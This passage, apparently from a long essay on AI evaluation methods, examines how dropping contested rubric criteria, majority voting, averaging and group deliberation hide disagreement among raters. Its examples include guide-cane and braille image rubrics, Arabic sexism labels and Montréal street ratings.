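An 80% threshold is unreliable in small groups. In a group of four, it requires all four to agree, so one person can block any criterion. If 90% of a community supports a criterion, four members picked at random will all support it only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so evaluators would throw out a widely shared criterion in about a third of such workshops. A criterion with only 70% support would still pass about a quarter of the time. Several of the workshops in India had four participants. The researchers did not apply a stated threshold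 or recruit at random, so these odds are only a rough guide, but they show that a single objection in a small group is weak evidence of what a community thinks.

### Perspectival homogenization

Leaving out contested criteria can be a case of what Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call "perspectival homogenization". This occurs when some part of an AI system's development excludes or weakens relevant disagreement without justification. The term concerns how views are handled within a single system, so it differs from the sameness that results when many organisations use similar models.

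Exclusion removes a view, as majority voting does when only the winning label is kept. Attenuation keeps the view but reduces its influence, for instance by giving other people's ratings more weight in an average. An evaluator could attenuate the tape criterion by giving it a tenth of the weight of the others. A rule that an image must meet every criterion has no weights, so either an image that fails the tape criterion is rejected or the criterion is excluded.

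Fazelpour and Fleisher argue for preserving relevant disagreement, not every minority position. They think disagreement is most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or when it requires knowledge that people gain from their own situation. In their example, an evaluator knows of other datasets that someone could combine with a model's output, so she spots a privacy risk that everybody else misses. Counting opinions would make her look like an outlier. They also warn against treating group membership as expertise. Members of a marginalised group are more likely to have insight into its oppression, but they gain it by working through the issue with others, and outsiders can gain it too.

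By this test, an objection is relevant if it comes from someone who knows that red bands signal deafblindness, but not if it comes from someone who mistook the bands for a candy cane pattern. The researchers in the cane study could tell these objections apart because they had asked for reasons, but someone who receives only the finished rubric cannot.

Fazelpour and Fleisher want evaluators to treat homogenization as a procedural risk and check for it at each stage of the work, for three reasons. First, fixing a problem at its source tends to work better than repairing the finished system. Second, different teams, often in different organisations, handle different stages, so the people who write a rubric may have no way to trace its later effects. Third, stating and defending assumptions is valuable even if the outcome stays the same.

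This third reason means that the tape decision could be open to criticism even if no score ever changed. Someone who accepts this reason doesn't have to prove harm before asking for the decision to be justified. But an argument about good procedure cannot establish that leaving out criteria entrenches dominant views, because that is a claim about results.

### Does leaving out criteria favour the dominant view?

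Johnson and colleagues warn that dropping contested criteria may reproduce hegemonic views. They cite *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to test how well AI systems handle different cultures. Dev and colleagues warn that models can reproduce a dominant culture if nobody tests them for it, and that raters who are too alike may call a model "fluent" simply because it meets the dominant culture's expectations. These worries are reasonable, but they concern which systems people test and who does the rating, so they would apply just as much to a rubric with no criteria excluded.

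Leaving out a criterion favours a dominant group only if that group is content with the results when nobody checks for it, which varies from case to case. Without the tape criterion, pictures of taped canes can pass, which suits deafblind people, a minority among cane users. If the researchers had kept a ban on tape, pictures of their canes would have failed. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a cane rubric without participants' help, the rubric required a red band, so leaving tape out did not reproduce the model's own description of a cane.

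The keyboard of the braille notetaker is a better example of the danger. Real devices have either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard. Blind participants consistently preferred to see braille keyboards, which draw attention to reading by touch and fit their campaigns for more investment in accessible technology. Yet the rubric accepts both, so if image generators tend to draw the keyboard that sighted people know, scoring them with the rubric will not discourage it. Participants shared this preference, so disagreement cannot explain why the rubric omits it, and the paper gives no reason. The researchers may not have wanted to fail an accurate picture. Whatever the reason, the result is the one expected under the hegemony argument.

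Judging by the keyboard example, the argument is most likely to hold when a rubric leaves out a requirement for something unusual. Without a rule about a feature, the generator follows patterns from its training data, where dominant groups are usually better represented, so the result tends to favour the common view. Leaving out a ban on something unusual, such as red tape, can have the opposite effect.

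The effect of leaving out contested criteria also depends on which group's view is dominant over which. The criteria that blind participants agreed on already counter the sighted majority's view. Their cane criteria exclude wooden walking sticks, which participants associated with sighted people. Their notetaker rubric excludes devices shaped like laptops with screens, whereas GPT-4o's rubric included a screen "for visual feedback". Leaving out the criteria they disagreed about did not change this, but it can hide differences *among* blind people. In that case, the dominant view would be that of the larger or more confident part of the community.

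No published study appears to have tested this directly by scoring the same outputs with and without the contested criteria and checking whose judgements each set of scores matched. To test it for the canes, someone would only need to mark which of the 50 images show tape and ask people on each side of the dispute to judge all 50.

The closest comparison, *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), deals with a different kind of disagreement. It built a test from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. A language model wrote 12,920 criteria for the test, and automatic filters then deleted 34.9% of them. The filters removed criteria that all 16 chatbots passed or all failed, and criteria on which a judge model changed its verdict when it ran again. They also removed any criterion that the two best chatbots failed and the worst one passed, on the assumption that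 it was inverted.

Before filtering, at least 14 of the 16 chatbots had the same rank under any two of the three judge models, and afterwards all 16 did. The average gap between neighbouring chatbots grew by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points, but most of that growth comes from scoring out of a smaller total. If the deleted criteria had not separated the chatbots at all, the same differences would have made up a larger share of that total, and the gap would have grown by about 54%. The wider gap is therefore poor evidence that the remaining criteria measure quality better.

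The filter for back-to-front criteria deserves more suspicion than the others. It surely catches some faulty criteria, but it would also delete a criterion that a minority of users cared about if the leading chatbots all neglected it and a weak one happened to meet it. Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not ask people whether they disagreed about any of the deleted criteria, so their results don't show how often this happens.

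### Reasons to leave contested criteria out

A core of agreed criteria is useful because nearly everyone consulted can recognise it as a minimum, and it can expose serious failures, such as a braille device with no braille on it. An evaluator can test whether generators can draw a guide cane at all without first settling the disagreement about tape.

Any rubric also has to be short enough to use. One project that Mushkani reviews worked for two years with 30 community organisations on images of public space. The participants came up with 634 concepts, too many to score thousands of images against, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, such as comfort and accessibility.

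Small samples are another reason for caution. With seven cane users, the researchers could not know whether objections to tape were common or rare in the UK. A rubric that banned or required tape would have looked like a community's standard, even if only a few people held that view. Leaving tape out at least avoids that false precision, although a score of 40% looks just as precise as a rule about tape would.

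Evaluators also want scores that other people can reproduce, and contested criteria may well make that harder. But agreement on a criterion doesn't guarantee reproducible scores. Participants had agreed that a Kasavu saree should have no "heavy embellishments", yet the two annotators gave the same answer on that criterion for only 58% of the images. The annotator who had run the workshops knew that a decorated border was acceptable, while the other thought the rule forbade all decoration.

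More agreement between scorers also does not always mean better measurement. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) examined how much different language models agree when they evaluate the same outputs. The average correlation between their scores rose from about 0.24 at the start of the comparison to about 0.62 when they used a common rubric structure. The paper attributes roughly 62% of the total agreement to that structure. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made judge models agree more with each other but not with people. A short list of easy criteria may produce very consistent scores and still miss what participants meant by "appropriate".

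Mushkani offers a workable test of when it is acceptable to simplify a disputed concept. The system should have a limited scope, documented reasons for its categories, and a record of alternatives and dissent, and the people affected should be able to seek revision or appeal. The cane rubric does fairly well on the first two conditions. The researchers say the rubric is specific to its cultural setting, and they call the decision to exclude contested criteria value-laden. Its record of dissent consists of one named example. Participants had no right to revise the rubric, since each took part in a single consultation.

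### Criteria that a judge model cannot apply

A criterion that everybody supports can still disappear if the LLM judge applies it badly. In the cultural artifacts study, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotator at least 80% of the time on fewer than half of the 48 criteria. On a tenth of the criteria, it agreed less than half the time. It did well on colours, with 98% agreement on whether a cane had white sections, but badly on shapes and arrangements, with 39% agreement on whether the dots on a notetaker formed valid braille.

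Johnson and colleagues kept all these criteria and reported the problem. A company that wanted a dependable automatic score might instead delete the ones that GPT-4o applied worst. Many of the criteria that GPT-4o applied badly were highly important to participants. Valid braille would be among the first deleted, although a blind person cannot read the device without it. It was also the hardest notetaker criterion to meet. The annotator found valid braille in 10% of the images and a proper keyboard, the next hardest criterion, in 34%.

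Overall agreement is a poor guide to which criteria a judge can apply reliably. One criterion for the board game is that its pits must be big enough to hold several playing pieces. GPT-4o agreed with the annotator on 84% of the images, but it passed every image, including those the annotator failed because the pits were too small. A company that kept criteria with at least 80% agreement would keep this one, even though it would have no effect on any score. To find such cases, an evaluator has to look separately at the images that a person failed.

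Newer judges are likely to detect more than GPT-4o did, but choosing criteria by how well judges agree could still bias a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 931 criteria for research reports. Their agreement coefficient was 0.48 for criteria marked "nice to have", 0.57 for supporting criteria and 0.53 for core ones. The differences are modest, but a filter based on judge agreement would still tend to remove the optional criteria first, and a feature that matters greatly to a few people can easily be labeled optional.

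*Thumb on the scale* (2026) compares the judge model and the author of a rubric to the umpire in a military wargame, who can influence the result more than any player. It argues that a rubric tuned for agreement will miss behaviour that the rubric's author did not foresee, such as an honest refusal. The paper does not test this claim, but the claim fits the board game example, where a respectable agreement figure hid the judge's failure to enforce a rule.

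### Who makes the final cut

Researchers usually decide which of the participants' ideas to keep, and disagreement is only one of their reasons for dropping some. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked members of the public how to prevent harms from AI in the news media. The team began with a ranking of harms based on people's ratings. A policy expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten with others from the top 20 that seemed easier to address through policy. The changes included removing clickbait and adding a lack of fact checking.

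Participants then suggested who should do what about each harm. The researchers merged similar suggestions and removed those that were not policy measures, such as asking families to step in when someone becomes addicted to AI content. This reduced the average number of suggestions per harm from 48 to 23. A second group ranked the remaining suggestions, so they could not prioritize any that the researchers had removed.

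These choices suited a project meant to inform policymakers, and Barnett and colleagues report them openly. But someone who sees only the final ranking could easily conclude that the public did not care about clickbait or had nothing to say about families.

An evaluator can prevent that kind of mistake by publishing the rejected criteria along with the rubric. Mushkani suggests that an audit of an AI system should look for a log of contested categories and the alternatives its makers considered. For the cane, the log would need only one entry on the red tape, recording how many of the seven participants objected to it and what they said.

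## How averaging and voting hide disagreement

Even if an evaluator keeps every contested criterion, combining many people's judgements into one score can hide the disagreement. The rule she uses to combine them determines what is lost.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose two systems draw braille notetakers. System X draws handsome devices with meaningless dots. The 80% of users who cannot read braille rate its pictures 0.9 out of 1, and the 20% who can read it give them 0.3. Everyone rates system Y's plainer pictures 0.75. X's mean is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78, so X beats Y. Other rules give different winners:

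| Rule | System X | System Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.78 | 0.75 | X |
| Share of users who rate it higher than the other | 80% | 20% | X |
| Share of users who give it at least 0.5 | 80% | 100% | Y |
| Lowest rating from any user | 0.3 | 0.75 | Y |

Unlike a vote, a mean reflects how strongly people feel. If the braille readers had scored X at 0.1, its mean would have fallen to 0.74 and Y would have won, but X would still have won a vote four to one. The mean therefore also depends on how people use the scale. An unhappy user who never scores below 0.3 lowers the mean less than an equally unhappy user who does.

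The mean also affects what developers work on. Raising the majority's rating of X from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 0.04 to the mean, and so does raising the braille readers' rating from 0.3 to 0.5. If raising the majority's rating is easier, developers may do that and leave the dots meaningless.

### Criteria that pass and raters who object

Majority voting has a stranger problem when a rubric has several criteria. Suppose a picture of a cane must have white sections and must not have a decorative pattern. Three raters judge one picture:

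| | White sections? | Free of decorative pattern? | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Rater B | Yes | No | Reject |
| Rater C | No | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Reject, 2 to 1 |

The picture passes if the evaluator takes a vote on each criterion and then applies the rubric, but it fails if she counts the raters' own verdicts. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it arises here even though each rater's answers are consistent.

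Adding criteria can worsen the conflict between voting by criterion and voting on verdicts. The guide cane rubric has seven criteria, and if seven raters each failed a picture on a different one, every criterion would pass by 6 to 1 although all seven raters rejected the picture. Voting by criterion can raise the pass rate above what a vote on verdicts would give, but cannot lower it. When an output must meet every criterion, raters who accept it have said yes to each one, so an output that most raters accept also wins every separate vote. With three raters and two criteria, the two methods conflict in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9%. Real answers are not spread evenly over those combinations, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

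Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no clever voting rule can remove the problem entirely. An evaluator might reasonably want a rule to meet four conditions:

1. It works whatever consistent judgements the raters hold.
2. It gives every rater equal weight.
3. It settles each question using only the raters' answers to that question, and treats all questions alike.
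4. It produces an answer to every question, and the answers fit together logically.

When the questions are linked, as two criteria and an overall verdict are, no rule can meet all four conditions, so the evaluator has to drop at least one of them.

The usual choice is to relax the third condition. She can have raters vote on each criterion and derive the verdict from the results, at the risk of passing outputs that most raters reject. This also lets whoever writes the rubric influence the verdict. If the writer merged the two cane criteria into one, "white sections and no decorative pattern", the same raters would reject the picture 2 to 1. She can instead count only overall verdicts. The picture then fails, but she cannot tell the developer what to fix, because most raters found no fault on each criterion.

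Giving up the fourth condition means leaving some questions open. If a verdict requires unanimity, for instance, many outputs won't get one. Giving up the second means letting one person decide. The first condition is sometimes unnecessary. If raters differ only in strictness, so that a stricter rater accepts nothing that a more lenient one rejects, majority voting gives consistent results. It can give inconsistent results when raters care about different things, which is common with contested criteria.

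Scoring by the share of criteria met avoids the contradiction if the evaluator averages all the individual answers. Four of the six answers about the cane are yes, so the picture scores 67%. If she first takes a majority vote on each criterion, the picture scores 100%.

### Neutral answers in the LIVS study

A vote can also combine one person's judgements. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the Montreal public-space project mentioned earlier. Its six criteria were accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The researchers used residents' judgements to tune Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator.

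Eighteen participants compared pairs of images. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, because people in a trial had found it hard to judge all six. For each criterion, they moved a slider towards the image they thought did better, or left it in the middle.

The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, needs one preferred and one rejected image per pair. The researchers therefore ignored how far people had moved the slider, excluded neutral answers and took a majority vote over the three criteria shown. If someone preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the model learned only that the left image was better. If someone preferred the left image on three of the six criteria and the right one on the other three, the winner would depend on which three the software happened to show.

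Afterwards, residents compared images from the tuned model with images from the original. They preferred the tuned model in 700 comparisons (33.3%), the original in 300 (14.3%) and neither in 1,100 (52.4%). These add up to 2,100, although the 2025 paper gives a total of 2,200. The same answers support very different headlines:

| Treatment of neutral answers | Calculation | Result for the tuned model |
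|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 700 ÷ 1,000 | 70% preferred it |
| Keep them in the total | 700 ÷ 2,100 | 33% preferred it |
| Split them evenly | 1,250 ÷ 2,100 | 60% preferred it |
| Count them as "no worse" | 1,800 ÷ 2,100 | 86% found it at least as good |

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports both the 70% and the 33%, and argues that a high neutral rate should prompt a review of what the images can be used for. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 50.2% to 54.5% for the neutral share. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent even though the workshop had only 25 participants.

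A neutral answer can mean several things. Mushkani found neutral answers more often when the two images looked alike, the prompt was vague, or the criterion depended on something a picture cannot show. Annotators may also choose neutral because they are tired or because the images have different strengths that balance out. The instructions for the training data told annotators that middle positions gave "no distinct preference data", which may have led some of them to pick a side.

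Leaving out neutral answers affects inclusivity and diversity more than other criteria, because participants gave more neutral answers for them. The tuned model improved most on criteria with more training data, such as comfort and invitingness. It drew clearer walkways and seating, but did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. Perhaps leaving out those answers steered the model towards qualities that are easy to see, though the generator may just have been bad at drawing ramps.

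The four headlines count comparisons, so "70% preferred it" does not mean that 70% of residents did. None of them measures how far residents disagreed with each other. The 700 and 300 comparisons could come from residents who disagreed about the same pairs, or from residents who agreed that the tuned model was better for some prompts and worse for others.

### Whose labels lose the vote

When raters vote on a label, a 2 to 1 split produces the same result as a unanimous vote. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) measured how often this matters in data for detecting sexism. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in it.

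The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. On 16.1% of all comments, or about 1,080, one annotator saw sexism but the majority label was "not sexist". The voting rule therefore changes how much sexism the dataset appears to contain. A majority vote labels 42% of the comments sexist. Requiring all three annotators to agree lowers the figure to 24%, and requiring only one raises it to 58%.

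Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. The annotators correctly labelled at least 95% of the clear-cut comments included as a hidden check. When they labelled 96 comments a second time, they repeated their first answer 93.4% of the time on average. Random slips at a rate consistent with that figure would split a panel of three on about one comment in ten, but these panels split on one in three. The comparison is rough because annotators probably slip more often on borderline comments, but some of the remaining splits could reflect real differences in where people draw the line.

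The majority label then becomes the ground truth for testing models. Answers from GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models differed from the majority label on 30–45% of the comments that had split the annotators, but on only 9–23% of the rest. Some of the answers counted as errors matched the outvoted annotator's label. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had the majority label "not sexist". One annotator had called 14 of them sexist.

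Gordon and colleagues argued in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021) that standard scores overstate how well models do on subjective tasks, because the scores compare a model's outputs with the combined label instead of with individual people's labels. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found a similar pattern in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A model trained on majority labels was right on 69% of test posts overall, but on 80% of posts where the raters agreed and 58% where they did not.

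Training on the raters' individual labels did not close the gap. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the gap must be addressed earlier, when people label the data. But their test is not entirely fair to the alternatives, because it still used the majority label as the right answer. A model that had learned the minority's view would have scored lower for expressing it.

Neither study can show which social groups lose these votes. HateXplain does not record who its raters were. In the Arabic study, each panel had two men and one woman, so a difference between the woman and the men could be a difference between individuals.

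Fleisig and colleagues, in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), explained that if a statement targets a group whose members are a minority of the raters, the majority can repeatedly be wrong about it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) offers some evidence by comparing models of how different demographic groups label content with a model of the majority vote. Most groups had rules that picked out content they considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity was linked to polarised labels in all but one of the toxicity and hate speech datasets it tested for this link, although some groups had few raters.

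A literature review, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), goes further and says that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Whether it does depends on who labels the data. In the safety study, most raters were women, and women were among the groups whose views were closest to the majority vote. Voting favours the largest group in the pool if its members tend to agree. That group is often socially dominant, but researchers can check whether this is true of their own raters.

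### Testing only on the cases people agree about

Some researchers avoid choosing between raters by discarding every item on which the raters disagree. An earlier dataset of Algerian comments, for instance, includes only those on which all three annotators agreed. This makes a test look cleaner and the judge being tested look better.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, provide figures for this effect. Professional writers produced dialogues for their dataset, UPHELD, and language models suggested alternative replies. Five annotators then compared each suggestion with the writer's own reply. The researchers measured how often an LLM judge, answering yes or no, matched the annotators' most common answer:

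| Annotators who gave the most common answer | LLM judge's agreement with it |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.755 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.93 |

All five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. If the judge's agreement on the rest was between 0.755 and 0.80, its agreement over the whole set would be roughly 0.80 to 0.83. An evaluator who kept only the unanimous items could report 0.93 for the same judge.

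Filtering out items on which raters disagreed can change how scoring methods rank. Subasic and colleagues trained three kinds of statistical model to predict human ratings of content from several automatic measures. A tree-based model did best with or without filtering, but the other two swapped places. On all items, a linear regression had a correlation of 0.47 with the human ratings, compared with 0.35 for a support vector machine. On the unanimous items, the support vector machine had the higher correlation, 0.89 to 0.77.

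Some of the unanimous items were also easy by design, because the researchers had included random replies and close paraphrases of the writer's reply as checks. Annotators agreed most on these. The disputes in UPHELD are mainly about whether two replies have the same content and style, so the size of the effect may differ for contested values. But discarding disputed items is probably more dangerous when values are contested, because those are the items that people's values lead them to answer differently.

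A high score on unanimous items is still useful, since a judge that fails clear cases will not be much help with hard ones. But the score becomes misleading when someone uses the judge on all items, including contested ones. A company that tests a judge on pictures of canes that raters agreed about, then applies it to every picture its generator draws, does not know how the judge treats pictures with red tape.

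### When combining judgements is sound

Aggregation works well when a question has one right answer, each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, and raters err independently. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three raters is right about 90% of the time, among five 94%, and among nine 98%. An example is asking people who read braille whether the dots in a picture form valid braille.

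Small panels can still distort comparisons between groups. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) simulated raters labelling items from two groups whose correct answers were the same on average. When most raters did better than chance, the gap majority voting created between the groups shrank towards zero as the number of raters grew. But with fewer than 15 raters, voting amplified the raters' bias. The human studies described here used only three or five raters per item. When most raters did worse than chance, adding more did not remove the gap.

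Independence is also easy to lose when a criterion is unclear, because many raters may misread it in the same way. For example, they might count the ordinary border of a Kasavu saree as "heavy embellishments". Adding raters who share the misreading only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The arithmetic is the same when there is no mistake to correct. Suppose 80% of a community accepts red tape on a cane and 20% objects. The majority of a random panel of three will vote for the larger group's view about 90% of the time, and the majority of a panel of nine will do so 98% of the time. Adding raters, which removes errors on a braille question, here removes the objectors' view from the result. An evaluator cannot tell from the vote counts alone whether the minority votes are errors or real objections. She can ask the same people again after a week, since random slips should change while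 firm views should not, and she can ask them for their reasons.

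## Reconciling disagreement through group discussion

In deliberation, participants give reasons for their judgements in a structured discussion and sometimes change their judgements after hearing each other. A cane user who objects to red tape on a cane may learn that it signals deafblindness and drop the objection, or may convince the others that taped canes misrepresent most canes. But people also give way because they are tired, outnumbered or impressed by a confident speaker. The structure should make participants more likely to be persuaded by reasons, and it should let an evaluator notice afterwards when something else changed their judgements.

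### The steps of a deliberative session

Suppose an evaluator invites cane users to decide whether a rubric should mention red tape. She could run the session in six steps:

1. She selects participants who are likely to differ, including deafblind people. Otherwise the group may agree only because nobody with an objection is there.
2. She gives everyone the same briefing on the pictures, the draft criterion and what the scores are for. This prevents disputes between people who are imagining different canes.
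3. Participants rate the pictures privately and write down their reasons. The first person to speak then can't set everyone else's starting point, and the evaluator has a baseline.
4. A facilitator leads an exchange of reasons. She invites quiet people to speak and stops the group from simply counting heads.
5. Participants rate the pictures again in private, so that someone who went along with the group out of politeness can still record their own view.
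6. The evaluator writes down who still disagrees and why. Without this record, a 7 to 3 result can later pass for unanimity.

A small group may lack an objector purely by chance. If 20% of cane users object to tape, a random group of four contains no objector about 41% of the time, and exactly one objector another 41% of the time. The evaluator could put at least two objectors in every group so that no objector has to argue alone. But objectors would then be overrepresented, so the groups' votes would not show how common the objection is in the community.

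The briefing can also bias the discussion, because whoever writes it chooses which facts the group starts from. A note explaining that red bands signal deafblindness helps people who didn't know this, but it also makes one side's best argument look official. People on each side could check the briefing before the session.

### Two projects that did not seek consensus

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) followed most of these steps to find out how people from marginalised groups in the United States want chatbots to behave. They held eight online discussions with 44 people in total. Each group had four to six members from one community: women, Latino people, African Americans or Southeast Asians. Beforehand, participants rated six to nine short chatbot conversations on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and explained their answers. The researchers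 had picked conversations they expected to be borderline.

A professional moderator then led a 90-minute discussion. After discussing each conversation, participants rated it again without seeing each other's ratings. In the first session with each community, the moderator asked what was missing from the examples, and the researchers used the answers to choose conversations for the second session. This partly addresses the problem that researchers' examples limit the criteria people think of.

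Two of the researchers turned participants' comments into rules. For instance, one participant's comment that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. The researchers then merged similar rules, leaving 38. Many required impartiality, which was missing from the rules that developers had published for the Claude and Llama 2 models. The choice of examples may explain some of that difference, since all the conversations dealt with harmful or hateful speech about the participants' own communities.

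Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their process was not fully deliberative, because participants never had to agree on a rule. The researchers built rules from complaints about answers and suggestions for better ones, but not from comments defending an answer. They kept a rule even if only one of the two researchers had noted it. One person's complaint could therefore be enough to add a rule, whereas with the cane rubric, strong disagreement was enough to remove a criterion. The researchers noticed tensions between some of the finished rules, such as those about being harmless and being helpful, and left these for later work.

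The article's main text does not compare ratings from before and after the discussions, so it gives no evidence that the discussions changed anyone's mind. Its results concern what people care about. *CALMA* (2025) similarly groups STELA with methods for identifying which values matter to people, rather than where they stand on each value.

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) gave participants more time. They worked with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Each participant wrote prompts for an image generator, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented privately on the pictures. The participants then met for four-hour workshops, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. The researchers left it to the participants to define "good" and "representation".

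Participants cared about more than whether a picture was accurate. They noticed what was missing, such as Sri Lanka's beaches and railway stations, and details from the wrong region. They objected to a picture of people boating at a Sikh temple, where nobody would do that. They also considered what a picture implied, for example when every Pakistani man had a beard.

In the Pakistani workshop, participants disagreed about pictures of women in traditional clothes. One said that the pictures should represent the culture and not "a small minority of women". Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a more modern part of society. This proposal could resolve the disagreement because it considers what a set of pictures should show, rather than each picture alone. The paper doesn't report whether the first participant accepted it. The proposal would need a criterion that covers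 a whole set of outputs, as would the complaint about endless heterosexual romances in the erasure workshops.

Qadri and colleagues write that not every dialogue reached consensus, but they do not report how many did. They value the conversations for helping participants work out what they wanted from the pictures. Both projects are therefore good models for finding criteria and learning what people mean by them, but neither shows how often a group can settle a contested criterion.

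### Scoring streets alone and then together

In *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) asked groups of Montréal residents to agree on ratings of street pictures. The researchers contacted more than 100 community organisations and interviewed 28 residents, 12 of whom later joined rating sessions in three groups of three to five. Each person first scored pictures of 20 streets alone, from 1 to 4, for accessibility, inclusivity, practicality and aesthetics. The group then discussed the scores and settled on a shared rating for each picture.

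In his doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) uses intraclass correlations to measure how closely ratings agreed. On all four criteria, the groups' shared ratings agreed with each other more than the individual ratings had. Agreement was lower for inclusivity than for aesthetics in both the individual and group ratings. Mushkani interprets this pattern as a sign that discussion brings people's judgments closer together without removing every disagreement.

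Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) report in *Negotiative Alignment* that group discussions cleared up some factual misunderstandings, such as whether a street had ramps. Disagreements that came from people's identities or cultural experience persisted.

The private scores include examples of both kinds. Some LGBTQ participants gave Rue de la Commune a 4 for accessibility, while wheelchair users gave it a 1. The scoring guide defines a 4 as "Fully accessible for all users", so a wheelchair user who describes the barriers there gives everyone else a good reason to lower their score. LGBTQ participants also often liked lively streets with rainbow flags, while older people tended to rate them lower because of noise and crowding. In this case, the two groups can fully understand each other's reasons and still prefer different streets.

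Mushkani reports that discussion also led some participants to reinterpret a criterion or notice different things in the pictures, and that the shared ratings were not simple averages of the private ones. On Vivian Avenue, private ratings for inclusivity averaged about 2.1, but the shared rating was 2.6. The LGBTQ participants' private ratings averaged above 2.6, while the averages for the other five demographic subgroups were between 1.7 and 2.0. The LGBTQ participants may have pointed out something the others had missed, or they may have been more forceful, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

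Mushkani and colleagues also tried to imitate this negotiation with a formula that gives extra weight to subgroups far from the current average. It raised the Vivian Avenue score from 2.07 to 2.22 in one round, then lowered it to 2.20 in the next. They call this a moderate shift towards the shared rating. But the formula pulls the score towards whichever subgroup is furthest from the average, and here that subgroup happened to have the highest ratings. This one example can't show that the formula reproduces what people do when they talk.

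The lower agreement on inclusivity may also come from vague wording in the scoring guide, not only from a conflict of values. The guide mentions greenery at every level of the aesthetics scale, and raters can see how much greenery a picture shows. For inclusivity, a 2 means "Some inclusivity measures present" and a 4 means "Fully inclusive and welcoming to all", so raters had to guess what counts as a measure and who might feel welcome. Mushkani found that raters still disagreed about inclusivity when the pictures were clear and well lit. Poor images therefore do not fully explain the disagreement, but this check does not rule out vague wording.

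The coefficient could be another cause. If the 20 streets were about equally inclusive, little of the variation in ratings would come from the streets, so an intraclass correlation would be low even if raters were never more than a point apart.

The groups may also have had little time for each picture. The article describes a session of about three hours with 120 pictures, which leaves at most 90 seconds to score each picture privately, discuss it and score it as a group. According to the thesis, the part of the study that measured agreement used 20 pictures, which would allow up to nine minutes each.

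### Agreement can rise without persuasion

A rating that represents four people is usually steadier than one person's rating, even if nobody has persuaded anybody. One person's unusually harsh score partly cancels another's unusually generous one. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in measurement theory, says how large this effect is:

reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

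Here r is the reliability of a single person's rating. If r is 0.3, the average of four people's ratings has a reliability of 1.2 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.63. So if agreement rises from 0.3 between individuals to 0.63 between groups of four, the increase is no more than averaging private scores would produce without any discussion. The formula assumes that raters are equally reliable and make independent errors.

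Whether this explains the Montréal result depends on which intraclass correlation the study used. One version gives the reliability of a single rating, and another gives the reliability of the average of all the ratings. With 12 people, a starting value of 0.3 and no discussion, the two versions behave quite differently:

| What the coefficient describes | 12 private ratings | Averages of three groups of four |
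|---|---|---|
| One rating, or one group's average | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| The average of all the ratings | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Pooling more than doubles the coefficient in the first row but doesn't change the second, because both columns contain the same 12 people's judgements. A rise in the second measure would therefore be evidence that discussion had an effect. The thesis's description of its agreement analysis doesn't specify which version of the intraclass correlation was used, so the reported rise could come partly or wholly from pooling.

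The thesis also finds that individual and group ratings were more closely aligned after discussion. This finding has a similar problem, because each member's view is already part of the group's rating. In a group of four where any two members' ratings correlate at 0.3, each member's rating will correlate at about 0.69 with the group average.

The project's own data could help answer the question. Someone could average the private scores within each group, measure the agreement among the three averages, and compare it with the agreement among the three shared ratings. If the shared ratings agree more, pooling can't explain the difference. With only three groups, though, the estimate would be very uncertain.

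### Experiments with known answers

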